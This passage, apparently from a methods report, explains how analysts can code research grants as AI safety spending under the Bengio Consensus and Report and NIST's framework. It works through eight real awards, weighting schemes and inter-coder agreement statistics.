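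Bengio's argument is about the best use of a scientific review, but a funder's total has a different purpose. A person refused medical care because a model misunderstood her dialect has been harmed by AI, whether or not scientists understand the cause well. Supporters of a broad definition can fairly reply that a field that studies how AI causes harm has no reason to leave her out. Vaishnaw's version is difficult to limit, though. If access to computing power is part of safety, a subsidy for a data centre could count as AI safety spending, and the total would no longer show whether research on dangerous failures was growing.

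Another argument for a narrow definition is that the safety label can be misused. The 2026 Consensus (Bengio and colleagues), citing Ren and colleagues (2024), warns against "safetywashing", which means using safety as a motive for research that brings no net safety benefit. A broader definition makes it easier to present a project on, say, the accuracy of tumour detectors as safety research.

The warning doesn't really favour a shorter list of topics, though. The Consensus gives it in the section on controlling highly capable systems, a topic any narrow definition would include. Its example is scalable oversight, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones. Researchers could use the same methods to build systems too capable for people to monitor. A grant to remove dialect bias might pass a test of net benefit more easily than a grant on scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues' concern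 supports a rule about what a project contributes, applied to every topic on the list.

The other main argument for a broad definition comes from critics of purely technical approaches. The Consensus cites Kalluri (2020), Dobbe and colleagues (2021), Birhane and colleagues (2022) and others for the point that technical methods of accommodating different viewpoints can distract from systematic bias and questions of social power. These critics were not discussing how to count grants, but their criticism applies to a definition that covers only technical work on advanced models. Under such a definition, a funder could report rising safety spending while paying for no research on who is harmed.

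The narrow side can also fairly reply that if technical methods don't reach the deeper problem, adding technical debiasing grants to the safety total won't measure progress on it either. The research these critics favour, on institutions and power, would mostly fail the Consensus's requirement that research be technical, and would only partly fit NIST's broad reading. An analyst persuaded by them would need to widen the list of properties and the kinds of research she counts, and none of the three documents contains a rule for doing both.

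## Writing coding rules from each document

After choosing a document, an analyst must turn its text into rules that a coder can apply to an abstract of a few hundred words. The table below rates the 2026 Consensus (Bengio and colleagues), the 2026 Report (Bengio and colleagues) and NIST's 2023 framework on seven tests of how easy this is. "Good" means that the text can be used more or less as written, "fair" that the codebook needs an added rule, and "poor" that the text is of little use or makes coding harder. The ratings are judgements, and a careful reader could set several of them one step higher or lower.

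| Test | Consensus 2026 | Report 2026 | NIST 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it state a boundary? | Good: technical research on making AI more trustworthy, with policy research out | Fair: emerging risks of general-purpose AI, but this limits a review of evidence, not a field of research | Poor: lists properties of systems and draws no line around safety research |
| Does it name the AI systems covered? | Good: general-purpose AI, with self-driving cars given as out of scope | Good: the glossary defines general-purpose and narrow AI, with examples | Good: all AI systems, so no award fails on this ground |
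| Are its categories fine enough? | Good: 21 numbered parts at the lowest level | Fair: 17 safeguards in one table, but only eight sections on risks | Fair: seven characteristics, four of which join two properties |
| Do its categories exclude one another? | Poor: removing dangerous knowledge from a model fits both 2.2.3 and 2.2.5 | Fair: a project can match a risk and a safeguard at once | Poor: resilience overlaps with robustness, which is under another characteristic |
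| Are its definitions usable on an abstract? | Good: most entries describe what researchers do | Fair: clear glossary, but abstracts seldom show whether a risk arises at the frontier | Fair: familiar words, but the definitions assume a system with a known use |
| Is it stable between editions? | Fair: same scope as 2025, but several topics moved and explainability lost its entry | Poor: bias and privacy were in the 2025 edition and are out of this one | Good so far: one version since 2023, with a revision under way |
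| Can it fairly be applied to older grants? | Poor: few grants before large language models could meet the scope condition | Poor: the same condition, and the frontier moves every year | Good: the properties mean much the same for a system built in 2010 |

Adding the ratings into one score would be a mistake, because how much each test matters depends on the job. An analyst who wants one recent year's total can almost ignore the last two rows, but for a 20-year series they matter more than the rest.

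The last row needs the most care. Suppose a funder has spent $5 million a year on robustness since 2015. In 2015 all of it went to projects on image classifiers, and by 2025 four-fifths went to projects on large language models. Under the Consensus or the Report, the total rises from zero to $4 million, although the budget never changed. The analyst shouldn't describe this rise as growing interest in safety. She can start the series in the first year when general-purpose models were a realistic subject for a grant, or publish a second series without the scope condition.

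### Fixing the edition and applying the scope conditions

The first step is to choose a document and an edition and to record both in every row of the data, because a note in the methods section will be lost when other people merge the spreadsheet with theirs. Each entry should also name the part of the document used, such as "Consensus 2026, main report", since the companion report on agents would give different answers. Definitions need the same label, as in "explainability, as the 2025 Consensus uses the word", so that using a definition doesn't imply that it is right.

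The coder then applies the scope conditions in a fixed order and records the first one the grant fails. One workable order is kind of work, type of AI system, then purpose.

- Kind of work: the grant has to pay for finding something out or developing a method. For the Consensus, the work must also be technical.
- Type of system: for the Consensus and the Report, the system that the researchers want to understand or make safer must be general-purpose. NIST's framework has no such condition.
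- Purpose: for the Consensus, at least one stated aim must be to make AI more trustworthy, even if the project also makes it more capable.

For the second condition, the 2026 Report has the more useful wording. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI in the glossary as a system designed for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", and give ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. A model that sorts chest scans into healthy and diseased is similar to the species classifier, and coders can classify most medical awards as narrow AI by this comparison. A language model that researchers have tuned for legal drafting still counts as general-purpose, as adapted models did under the 2025 edition.

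The Report's limit to emerging risks is much harder to apply, because few applicants write that their problem "arises at the frontier of AI capabilities". The simplest rule is to treat the limit as met whenever a project matches one of the eight risk sections or one of the listed safeguards, since the Report already applied the limit in choosing them.

If time allows, coders can also record the topic of grants that fail the scope condition. These grants stay out of the total, but anyone who disagrees with the condition can drop it and recalculate without rereading the abstracts.

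### Matching the abstract to a category

For grants that pass, the coder finds the section of the document that describes what the researchers will do, records its number, and copies the words from the abstract that decided the classification. A reviewer can check a copied phrase in seconds. Copying the phrase also helps coders separate what the researchers will study from what they hope will follow. If the only relevant phrase is "our results may also lead to more explainable AI" in the last sentence of the abstract, explainability is a hoped-for benefit and not the subject of the research.

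Suppose an abstract reads, "We will keep safety training effective in languages with little online text." The words "keep safety training effective" match this grant to robustness, though a coder might think of fairness because the people affected speak less common languages. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem under adversarial training, the practice of training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. They cite evidence that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in under-represented languages.

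A grant can have several categories but only one main category, which is the one that covers the most stated aims. If there is a tie, the main category is that of the first-listed aim. Breakdowns use only the main category, so that the parts add up to the total. The other categories are useful for questions such as how many projects involve privacy at all.

Overlaps within a document need their own tie-breaking rules. In the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues discuss filtering hazardous text out of training data in both 2.2.1, on training data, and 2.2.5, on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They discuss hardware monitoring in both 3.1 and 4.1. Their policy note lists directions, such as shared incident reporting, that cut across all seven policy areas. A codebook could assign filtering to 2.2.5 if the abstract mentions open-weight models and to 2.2.1 otherwise. Either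 section is defensible as long as every coder follows the same rule.

### When the abstract is silent

If an abstract mentions only "deep neural networks" or "machine learning models", the coder should enter "cannot tell" for the type of system rather than guess from the university or the researcher's reputation.

Before using the code, the coder can check the title, the programme and one further source that the codebook names, such as the first publication listed in the award record. Without the limit of one further source, coders could spend longer researching the awards that interest them and would resolve those awards more often. The codebook can also set a date before which abstracts that don't specify the type of AI are coded as narrow, since a 2012 abstract about neural networks, for example, isn't about a modern chatbot.

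"Cannot tell" means that a coder read the abstract and could not decide from it, while an empty cell means that nobody has looked. Under NIST's framework, "Cannot tell" does not change the total.

### Weights and the OECD markers

The last step is to assign a weight, which determines how much of the award's money counts. Development aid offers a long-running precedent. The OECD asks donors to score each project against policy objectives such as gender equality, biodiversity and climate change mitigation. A donor enters 2 ("principal") if it wouldn't have undertaken the project without the objective, 1 ("significant") if the objective was deliberate but wasn't the main reason for the project, and 0 ("not targeted") if it checked and found that the project doesn't pursue the objective. A donor that hasn't checked leaves the field empty.

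The marker applies to the whole project. If a donor marks a $10 million irrigation scheme "significant" for climate adaptation, the marker doesn't show whether adaptation cost $500,000 or $6 million. Donors that want a spending figure apply a percentage afterwards. The European Commission counts 100% of principal projects and 40% of significant ones as climate finance, and other donors have used other shares, up to 100% for both. The same irrigation scheme can add $4 million to one donor's total and $10 million to another's.

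Critics have objected to the lack of a common percentage and to donors marking their own projects. In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa (2011) found extensive over-reporting of climate aid by donors and linked it partly to domestic political incentives. Totals for different objectives also can't be added together, because one project may carry several markers.

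A grant coder can borrow the three labels and avoid some of these problems. An award is "principal" if the project would make no sense without the aim that matches the document, and "significant" if a stated aim matches but the project would stand without it. The Texas A&M project on medical images is "significant" under NIST's broad reading, because its work on efficient training could go ahead without the interpretability work. The analyst should store the label and apply the percentage at the end, so that anyone who prefers 50% to 40% can change one number.

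An outside analyst also gains little from inflating a funder's total, unlike a donor with a climate promise to keep. But applicants write the abstracts, and they have good reason to mention whatever the funder currently favours. A coder who asks what the researchers will do is less likely to be misled by this than one who counts words.

### One codebook entry in full: explainability

The entry below shows how one component needs different rules under different texts.

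| | Definition | Include | Exclude | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus 2025 | Methods that attribute a model's behaviour to specific features of its input (2.3.3) | A method that shows which words in a prompt made a chatbot refuse; a test of whether such explanations are accurate | The same method for a single-purpose scan reader | Checking whether a chatbot's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer: include, with interpretability as the main category |
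| Consensus 2026 | No entry; the nearest is understanding system behaviour and cognition (2.3.3) | Explaining a language model's answers by examining its internal representations, or through experiments borrowed from psychology | A clearer display of explanations, with no work on understanding the model | Tracing an answer to features of the prompt: include as "implied", with a flag so that others can remove it |
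| Report 2026 | No entry; the glossary entry for interpretability covers why a model "generated a particular output or decision" | Analysing a language model's internal computations to find harmful behaviour (3.3) | Explanations meant only to make an app more pleasant to use | Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception: include, with monitoring as the main category |
| NIST 2023 | A representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation (3.5), taken together with what its outputs mean for its purpose | The DePaul project; descriptions of any AI system suited to the user's role, knowledge and skill | Keeping records of who decided to deploy a system, which belongs to accountability and transparency | Studying whether radiologists trust explanations too readily: include, with fairness as a second category because NIST counts errors in human judgement as a form of bias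 |

Under the narrow NIST reading, the last row counts only if the project also passes the test for "safe". For the 2025 Report, the entry can use the passage on explaining why AI systems act as they do (3.4.2).

The row for the 2026 Report also changes a code in the crosswalk. Explainability and interpretability were coded as only "implied" in that edition, based on the table of contents and the executive summary, but Section 3.3 reviews specific methods. Bengio and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which tools for analysing a language model's internal computation helped evaluators find harmful behaviour. They list interpretability tools among the safeguards, but report that developers have made little use of them in production and that experts disagree about their promise. Interpretability and the combined row in the crosswalk therefore become a "research topic", and the change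 between the two editions of the Report is limited to privacy and fairness. Explainability on its own stays "implied", because the passage is about looking inside models and only the glossary links this to explaining single answers.

A project can fall into different categories in different documents, even when the wording is identical. For example, a project might trace a language model's answers back to the training examples that shaped them. Song and colleagues treat this as interpretability, the 2026 Consensus moves it to training data, and NIST mentions it as an aid to transparency and accountability (3.4). The project counts under all three, but a coder who searched only the explainability entry of each codebook would find it once, at most. Each entry should therefore specify where to code neighbouring topics.

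The "exclude" column is more useful than the "include" column because coders mostly disagree about borderline projects, such as a dashboard, a training course for doctors or a simpler model that happens to be easy to follow. They rarely disagree about a project called "explaining the decisions of large language models". When a borderline case comes up, the analyst should add it to the entry with the decision and the date, and recode any earlier awards that the decision affects.

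### Awards of unknown type

Three choices usually change a total more than any single definition does, and the treatment of "cannot tell" often has the largest effect. Suppose 100 awards of $500,000 each match a topic in the Consensus. Forty concern general-purpose AI, 30 concern narrow systems and 30 are coded "cannot tell." The total for general-purpose AI is $20 million without the "cannot tell" awards and $35 million with all of them. Dividing them 40 to 30, like the known awards, gives about $28.6 million.

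Some abstracts don't specify what kind of AI system the award covers. Researchers who work on large language models usually say so, because it helps them win the grant, so leaving it unspecified is some evidence of a narrow system and a reason to leave these awards out. The reason to include them is strongest in theoretical work, because researchers who prove results about all neural networks have no reason to name chatbots, even though the results apply to chatbots too. Dividing these awards between the categories in proportion to the rest would assume that their abstracts resemble the others, and the first argument suggests that they don't.

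The analyst can often tell if she was wrong to include or exclude awards with no stated type of system. If she wrongly excludes them, they will be concentrated in theory programmes, and the total may jump in the year when applicants began to name language models, with no matching rise in the number of awards on the topic. If she wrongly includes them, reading the papers from 20 of them will turn up mostly image classifiers and sensor data. The best default is to leave these awards out of the headline total and print their value beside it. In the example, that means "$20 million, plus $15 million for which the type of system is unknown".

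### Full or partial weight

Mixed awards raise a similar problem. In a set of 20 awards of $600,000 each, five might be wholly about safety and 15 might have one safety aim among several. Counting all 20 in full gives a safety total of $12 million. Counting the mixed awards at 40% gives $6.6 million, and leaving them out gives $3 million.

Full weight is easy to reproduce and doesn't imply precision that the records lack. It suits a question such as "how much money went to projects with a safety aim?" Partial weight suits the question "how much was spent on safety?", which most readers think is the one being answered. But 40% is a convention, and one project may spend 5% on its safety aim while another spends 70%.

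If full weight is wrong, a few large research centres dominate the total, because a centre with 12 aims nearly always has one on trustworthy AI. The average "safety" award then looks much bigger than the average award elsewhere in the same agency. To check a partial weight, the analyst can take 20 mixed awards and calculate the share of their publications that deal with the safety aim. If the average is 15%, a weight of 40% is too high. Publications are a rough guide to spending, but a better one than a percentage taken from elsewhere. Until someone has done that check, she should publish the total at both full and partial weight.

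### Inheriting a programme's label

The last choice is whether to count an award because its programme has "safe" or "trustworthy" in the title. This is defensible because programme staff and reviewers read the full proposal, while the coder sees only the abstract. A call for proposals may also require a safety plan that the abstract never mentions. But funders name programmes for many reasons, including politics. The title also reflects the funder's idea of safety, so a count based on it does not measure how well awards match the Consensus, the Report or NIST's framework.

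If the analyst wrongly inherits labels from programmes, every award in a programme has the same code, and the "words relied on" column is empty or repeats the programme's title. Totals also jump when an agency launches or renames a programme. For example, if a funder moves $8 million of existing machine-learning grants into a new "trustworthy AI" programme, the total rises by $8 million although no new project was funded. If coders wrongly ignore the label, they reject most awards from a programme that exists to fund safety research. In that case, the codebook may be too strict, or the agency may publish abstracts for the general public that leave out the technical aims.

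An analyst can quickly test the labels by hiding the programme names, having someone code 30 awards from their abstracts alone, and comparing the results with them. If 27 of the 30 match, the analyst can reasonably rely on the label for the programme's other awards from those years, but if only 12 match, the analyst has to read every abstract.

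## Eight awards coded under each document

The eight awards in the table below each represent a different kind of work that funders describe as trustworthy or safe AI. An analyst can code them under all six columns of the crosswalk and see how much the totals change between columns. The awards are hand-picked, so the shares computed from them illustrate the method and do not estimate national spending. The set has no award for aligning or interpreting a language model, which greatly affects the results for the Consensus and the Report.

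DARPA is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and UKRI is UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder.

| Award | Funder | Amount counted | Dates | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | DARPA | $3,088,765 | About December 2019 to February 2024 | Develop defences against inputs designed to deceive machine-learning models |
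| XAI, Oregon State University | DARPA | $6,500,000 | Announced June 2017; programme ended 2021 | Make systems such as autonomous vehicles and robots able to explain their decisions |
| Fairness in the public sector, New York University (NYU) | NSF, with Amazon | $625,000 | February 2021 to January 2025 | Reduce bias where algorithms support city inspections, policing and courts |
| Privacy auditing, Penn State | NSF | $379,224 | July 2025 to June 2030 | Measure how easily attackers can extract private data from models trained on tables |
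| Autonomous-driving safety | NSF, with Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | To July 2027 | Test methods and tools for learning-enabled systems on small self-driving vehicles |
| TRAILS, University of Maryland and partners | NSF and NIST | $17,190,049 | June 2023 to May 2028 | Involve affected communities in designing, testing and governing AI |
| TAS-S, Lancaster and Cranfield universities | UKRI, with industry | $4,810,000 (£3.7 million) | From 2020 | Study the security of autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles and drones |
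| SABER, BAE Systems | DARPA | $3,888,370 | Awarded 1 February 2026 | Secure AI for use on the battlefield |

The amounts add up to $36,881,408, and TRAILS alone accounts for 47% of that.

### Settling the amounts

Funders and universities often publish more than one figure for the same award. Ventsias (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, describes TRAILS as a $20 million award, but HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal record, lists $17,190,049 committed so far, up from an initial $2.25 million. HigherGov's breakdown by budget account totals only $7,626,273, so an analyst who used that total would understate the award by more than half.

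The table uses the money committed so far where a record shows it, and the announced sum otherwise. For the Penn State award, AI Analytics' *Privacy Auditing Frameworks and Defenses for Machine Learning Models* lists $379,224 committed out of an estimated $632,430. The university's announcement, *Preventing privacy breaches and strengthening trust in AI*, gives the larger number. The drawback of committed sums is that they keep growing. The GARD agreement started at $174,000, according to HigherGov, so an analyst who downloaded the record in its first year would have entered less than 6% of the final amount.

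Private money is harder to remove from the totals. NYU's *National Science Foundation, Award IIS-2040898* gives a total of $1 million, including $375,000 in unrestricted gifts from Amazon. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the budgets in its award list exclude Amazon's share, so the table counts only the $625,000 from NSF. Cranfield University describes the British award as a £3.7 million project funded by UKRI and industry but doesn't give the split, so the table counts the whole sum and overstates the public part. The total for the driving award may include charitable money for the same reason.

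Most of these figures come from secondary sources. HigherGov, AI Analytics and GrantEngine republish public award data, and the Oregon State figure comes from a trade-press report, *OSU Gets $6.5M DARPA Grant for AI Research* (2017). These sources are good enough for a worked example, but an analyst publishing a total should look up each award number in the funder's database.

Pounds are converted to dollars at $1.30, a rounded rate for November 2020. A rate of $1.20 or $1.40 would change the overall total by $370,000, or about 1%. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, although the awards span nine years.

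### Coding the awards

Awards marked "principal" count at 100%, those marked "significant" at 40%, and everything else at zero. At this stage, every award has the same code under all four editions of the Consensus and the Report, so the table merges the editions.

| Award | Words that decided the type of system | Consensus and Report, all four editions | NIST, narrow | NIST, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
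| GARD | "ML models" | Cannot tell (principal if general-purpose) | No | Principal: secure and resilient |
| XAI | "autonomous vehicles and robots" | Out: narrow system | No | Principal: explainable and interpretable |
| NYU fairness | "inspections, policing, and courts" | Out: narrow system | No | Principal: fair |
| Penn State privacy | "trained on tabular data" | Out: narrow system | No | Principal: privacy-enhanced |
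| Autonomous driving | "autonomous driving scenarios" | Out: narrow system | Principal | Principal: safe |
| TRAILS | "AI systems" | Cannot tell (significant if general-purpose) | No | Principal: several characteristics |
| TAS-S | "driverless vehicles, drones" | Out: narrow system | Significant | Principal: secure and resilient |
| SABER | "Artificial Intelligence" | Cannot tell (principal if general-purpose) | No | Principal: secure and resilient |

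Three awards study narrow systems. The driving award is the easiest to classify, because Casper and Mindermann name self-driving cars as out of scope. The NYU team works on decisions in public services, which NYU says include housing inspections, and each tool involved does a single task. At Penn State, Shagufta Mehnaz studies models trained on data such as patient records and loan applications, according to the abstract that AI Analytics reproduces.

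The word "robots" alone doesn't exclude the Oregon State award, since a general-purpose model can also control robots. But the project began in 2017, and the university expected its later stages to involve robotics and unmanned aircraft. According to XAITK, a site for software the programme produced, researchers across the programme tested their methods on two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy. Nothing there suggests a general-purpose system.

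**Awards that stay unknown.** The GARD record describes the award's purpose only as research supporting the programme, and DARPA's descriptions of the programme support two readings. DARPA's *GARD* describes the attacks of interest as tiny changes to an input that fool a classifier, which suggests narrow systems. But DARPA (2019) also described such attacks as applicable to "virtually any ML application", and a defence that works for any model would work for a chatbot. A codebook with a 2020 cut-off date for unspecified systems would code the award as narrow.

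SABER is harder to code. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces the award notice, whose description opens with the reason for choosing a cost-reimbursement contract. The title shows that the subject is security and robustness, and the notice's industry code confirms that the contract is for research and development. "Battlefield" may suggest target recognition, but the system could also be a language model, since armed forces can use those too.

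The TRAILS award is expensive and hard to classify. Its abstract refers to "AI systems" throughout and names two areas of application, with social media platforms and autonomous systems as examples. Both lean towards narrow AI, but they are only examples, and the institute opened in June 2023, when language models were already a common research subject. "Cannot tell" is the most accurate code, although a coder who treated the two areas as a complete list could justify excluding the award.

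Even if TRAILS concerns general-purpose AI, it gets only partial weight. One of its four research areas covers algorithms and tools for transparency and robustness, which match all four editions. Another develops ways to measure how people perceive explanations. The other two, community participation and AI governance, mostly fall outside the Consensus, which is limited to technical research. The institute could exist without the matching work, so the label is "significant".

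The driving award passes the narrow NIST reading, though the coder has to rely on the funding programme for the reason. GrantEngine attributes the funding to a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. NSF ran its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy, so the award very probably belongs to that programme. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* asks for systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". Another award in the programme, Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, names collisions with other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazard.

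TAS-S gets partial weight because preventing harm to people is a stated aim, but the security work could be done without that aim. The abstract in Istanbul Technical University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* presents the project as new methods for security. In Lancaster University's *TAS-S*, though, the researchers want autonomous systems to stay "safe and secure" on their missions, and Cranfield adds the security of users and their surroundings.

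GARD is the closest call among the awards not coded "significant". DARPA called deceptive inputs an "acute safety challenge" and gave the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit, which is clearly a danger to life. But the example illustrates why the programme exists, and the programme's goal is to defend machine learning in general. Coding GARD as "significant" would add $1.2 million to the narrow total.

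XAI's stated aims were effectiveness and trust, which are good reasons to fund explanations but are different from preventing injury. *XAI* (2022), a synopsis from the US defence department's testing office (DOT&E), warns that systems that can't explain themselves will be less effective. Alan Fern, of the Oregon State team, argued that people won't use such systems for critical applications until they trust them.

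### The shares

The safety share under each column is the sum of each award's amount times its weight, divided by the sum of the amounts:

share = Σ (amount × weight) ÷ Σ amount

Under the narrow NIST reading, the driving award counts in full, at $400,000, and TAS-S counts at 40% of its $4,810,000, or $1,924,000. Together they come to $2,324,000, which is 6.3% of $36,881,408.

| Column | "Cannot tell" counted as no | "Cannot tell" counted as yes |
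|---|---|---|
| Consensus 2025 | 0% | 37.6% |
| Consensus 2026 | 0% | 37.6% |
| Report 2025 | 0% | 37.6% |
| Report 2026 | 0% | 37.6% |
| NIST, narrow | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| NIST, broad | 100% | 100% |

The share ranges from 0% to 100%, and both extremes depend heavily on how the set was built. A set with one award for each kind of trustworthy-AI work will nearly always score about 100% under a broad reading that counts every kind. That figure also counts all of TRAILS's funding, although TRAILS runs courses for audiences from secondary schools to executives. If a fifth of its money went to teaching and the analyst excluded it, the share under the broad reading would be 90.7%.

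The zeros mean that no award in the set is clearly about general-purpose AI. The upper figure of 37.6% represents $13.9 million, made up of $6.9 million from TRAILS, $3.9 million from SABER and $3.1 million from GARD. Dividing the unknown awards in the same proportions as the known ones would leave the share at zero, because every award of known type is narrow.

Replacing SABER with an award of the same size whose abstract was clearly about interpreting language models would raise the lower figure in all four columns from 0% to 10.5% and leave the upper figure at 37.6%. The gap between them would narrow by more than a quarter.

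### Type of system or choice of component

To find out whether the spread comes from the general-purpose condition or from the topics, the analyst can drop the condition and code the topics alone. She then needs a rule for the weaker placement codes. Here "implied" counts, and "harm only" counts when the researchers measure the harm. The Penn State project passes under the Consensus because its goal is "assessing privacy risks". The NYU project fails there because its researchers want to minimise bias rather than measure it.

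| Column | Condition applied, "cannot tell" as no | Condition dropped | Condition dropped, "implied" not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus 2025 | 0% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Consensus 2026 | 0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Report 2025 | 0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Report 2026 | 0% | 69.3% | 51.7% |

Type of system has the largest effect on the results under the Consensus and the Report. The 2025 Consensus and the broad NIST reading differ by 100 points, and 70 of those disappear when the condition on system type is removed. Another 28 come from the partial weight on TRAILS and two from the fairness award. If all three unknown awards concerned general-purpose AI, the gap would be 62 points, with type of system accounting for 33 and TRAILS and the fairness award still accounting for 30.

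The choice of edition, which determines whether bias and privacy count, has much less effect in this set. With the condition dropped, the total is 72.0% under the 2025 Report and 69.3% under the 2026 Report. The fairness and privacy awards make up only 2.7% of the money, so coding them differently has little effect on the total. If a funder spent heavily on fairness, the same two codes could move the total by tens of points.

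Explainability matters more because the Oregon State award is large. Under the 2026 editions the topic is only "implied", so an analyst who doesn't count implied topics leaves out $6.5 million, which lowers the covered share of funding by nearly 18 percentage points.

By contrast, the 94-point difference between the NIST framework's two readings comes entirely from the choice of components, because the framework covers every kind of AI system. TRAILS accounts for half of the difference, and XAI, SABER and GARD account for most of the rest.

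### Small decisions about large awards

The label on TRAILS affects the upper figure for the Consensus and the Report more than any other judgement. Counting 40% of the award gives 37.6%, counting all of it gives 65.5%, and leaving it out of the numerator gives 18.9%. The analyst could instead weight the award by how many of its four research parts match. If only the technical part matches, a quarter of the money counts and the share is 30.6%. If the work on perceptions also matches, half counts and the share is 42.2%. The record doesn't show how the institute divides its budget, so she can't say which figure is closest.

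The narrow reading is also sensitive to a single word. The TRAILS partners want to foster innovation "while keeping communities safe, engaged, and informed". If a coder marked the award "significant" because of the word "safe", the narrow share would rise from 6.3% to 24.9%. The research plan does not support that code, since none of its four parts has preventing injury as its main aim. The institute does fund some work of that kind, and its fourth round of seed grants includes a project to make autonomous drones safer. But Ventsias puts the whole round at just over $515,000, or 1.4% of the money in the set, and its largest grant at $160,000.

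The shares also change if the driving research is coded as a whole programme. NSF announced $10.9 million for that programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Replacing the single $400,000 award with that sum raises the narrow NIST share to 27.1%. NSF described the programme as covering both autonomous and generative AI, so its type of system becomes "cannot tell", and the upper figure for the Consensus and the Report rises to 52.2%. An analyst who codes programmes and one who codes awards could both follow their rules correctly and report shares that differ by 15 points or more.

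Giving each grant its programme's label would cause similar trouble in Britain. UKRI set up the autonomous systems programme to ensure that such systems are "safe, reliable, resilient, ethical and trusted", according to National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems*. If TAS-S were labelled by that aim, it would count in full, and the narrow share would rise from 6.3% to 14.1%. But every other project in the programme would get the same label, and UKRI lists one on governance and regulation.

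Programme names can also mislead about the component. Amazon Science lists a $625,000 award to Duke University under the fairness programme. The Duke researchers match treated patients with similar untreated ones to estimate how well a treatment works, then use small decision trees to find groups that should receive similar care. Under NIST's broad reading, a coder who read the description would probably file much of that work under "explainable and interpretable" rather than "fair", the category the programme's name suggests.

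The choice of award within a programme also affects the percentages. Charles River Analytics led another XAI team on a four-year contract worth nearly $8 million. Using that award instead of Oregon State's would raise the total by about $1.5 million. If the coder still judged the system to be narrow, the upper figure for the Consensus and the Report would fall from 37.6% to 36.1%, a small change compared with those TRAILS can cause.

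## Testing whether coders agree, and what earlier counts found

DARPA's award for defending models against deceptive inputs was borderline under the narrow NIST reading, and TRAILS was borderline under almost every reading. An analyst who settles such cases alone can't tell whether her answers come from the codebook or from her own habits. To find out, she can give a second person the same codebook and the same sample of awards, and compare answers only after both have finished. If they often disagree, other analysts probably won't be able to reproduce her total.

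The second coder has to be independent. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts judged 198 agent outputs without seeing the models' names, the automated scores or each other's answers. The researchers calculated agreement before a third expert settled the disputes. For grants, this would mean hiding any codes assigned in an earlier pass, and the programme name too if the codebook tells coders to ignore it.

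### Cohen's kappa in a worked case

Suppose two coders each decide whether 100 awards count as AI safety research. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 80 awards, so raw agreement is 0.80. They would agree on some awards even if both were guessing. If A said yes at random 45% of the time and B 35% of the time, they would both say yes to 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.1575 of the awards and both say no to 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.3575. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.515.

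Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.515) ÷ (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

Kappa barely reflects whether the coders' disagreements cancel out, which matters a great deal for a funding total. If each award is worth $500,000, coder A reports $22.5 million and coder B reports $17.5 million. If the 20 disagreements had split ten each way, kappa would have been almost the same, at 0.58, but both coders would have reported $20 million. The analyst should therefore publish each coder's total next to the kappa.

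### Reading the number

On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The invented coders' agreement falls just short of "substantial". Many specialists in content analysis are stricter: they want at least 0.80 and accept 0.67 to 0.80 only for tentative conclusions, so they would have these coders return to the codebook. The cut-offs are conventions, and people apply them loosely. *ReasoningShield* (2025), for example, calls a value of exactly 0.80 "almost perfect".

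The same kappa can also mean different things in different samples. When nearly all the answers are the same, chance agreement is high, which lowers kappa for a given level of raw agreement. Suppose that, out of 100 awards, both coders say yes to 5 and no to 75, and they disagree on the other 20, with each coder saying yes to ten. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but kappa is only about 0.22. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators agreed on 95.6% of their gender-bias labels, yet kappa was 0.776, which implies chance agreement of about 80%. Safety awards are rare in a general list of computing grants, so the analyst should report the four counts as well as the kappa.

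Hard cases lower kappa too. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for labels on harmful prompts and describes this as unsurprising, because it used prompts that a strong safety filter had misclassified. A sample made up of awards like TRAILS would have a low kappa for the same reason. It is better to draw the main sample at random and report a set of borderline awards separately.

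Small samples make kappa estimates imprecise. For the 100 invented awards, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.75, which covers most of the "moderate" and "substantial" ranges. In the phone-agent study, the interval was 0.689 to 0.853 for all 198 outputs and 0.570 to 0.910 for the 40 borderline ones.

A low kappa may be due more to the categories than to the coders. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.13 for the Kenyan part of a hate-speech dataset, even though its builders had recruited local fact-checkers as annotators. The researchers treat such low agreement as evidence about the taxonomy. An analyst can locate the problem by calculating kappa for each question in the codebook. If two coders agree on the type of system but disagree on whether a topic is "implied", more training won't help much, and the codebook entry needs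 a clearer rule.

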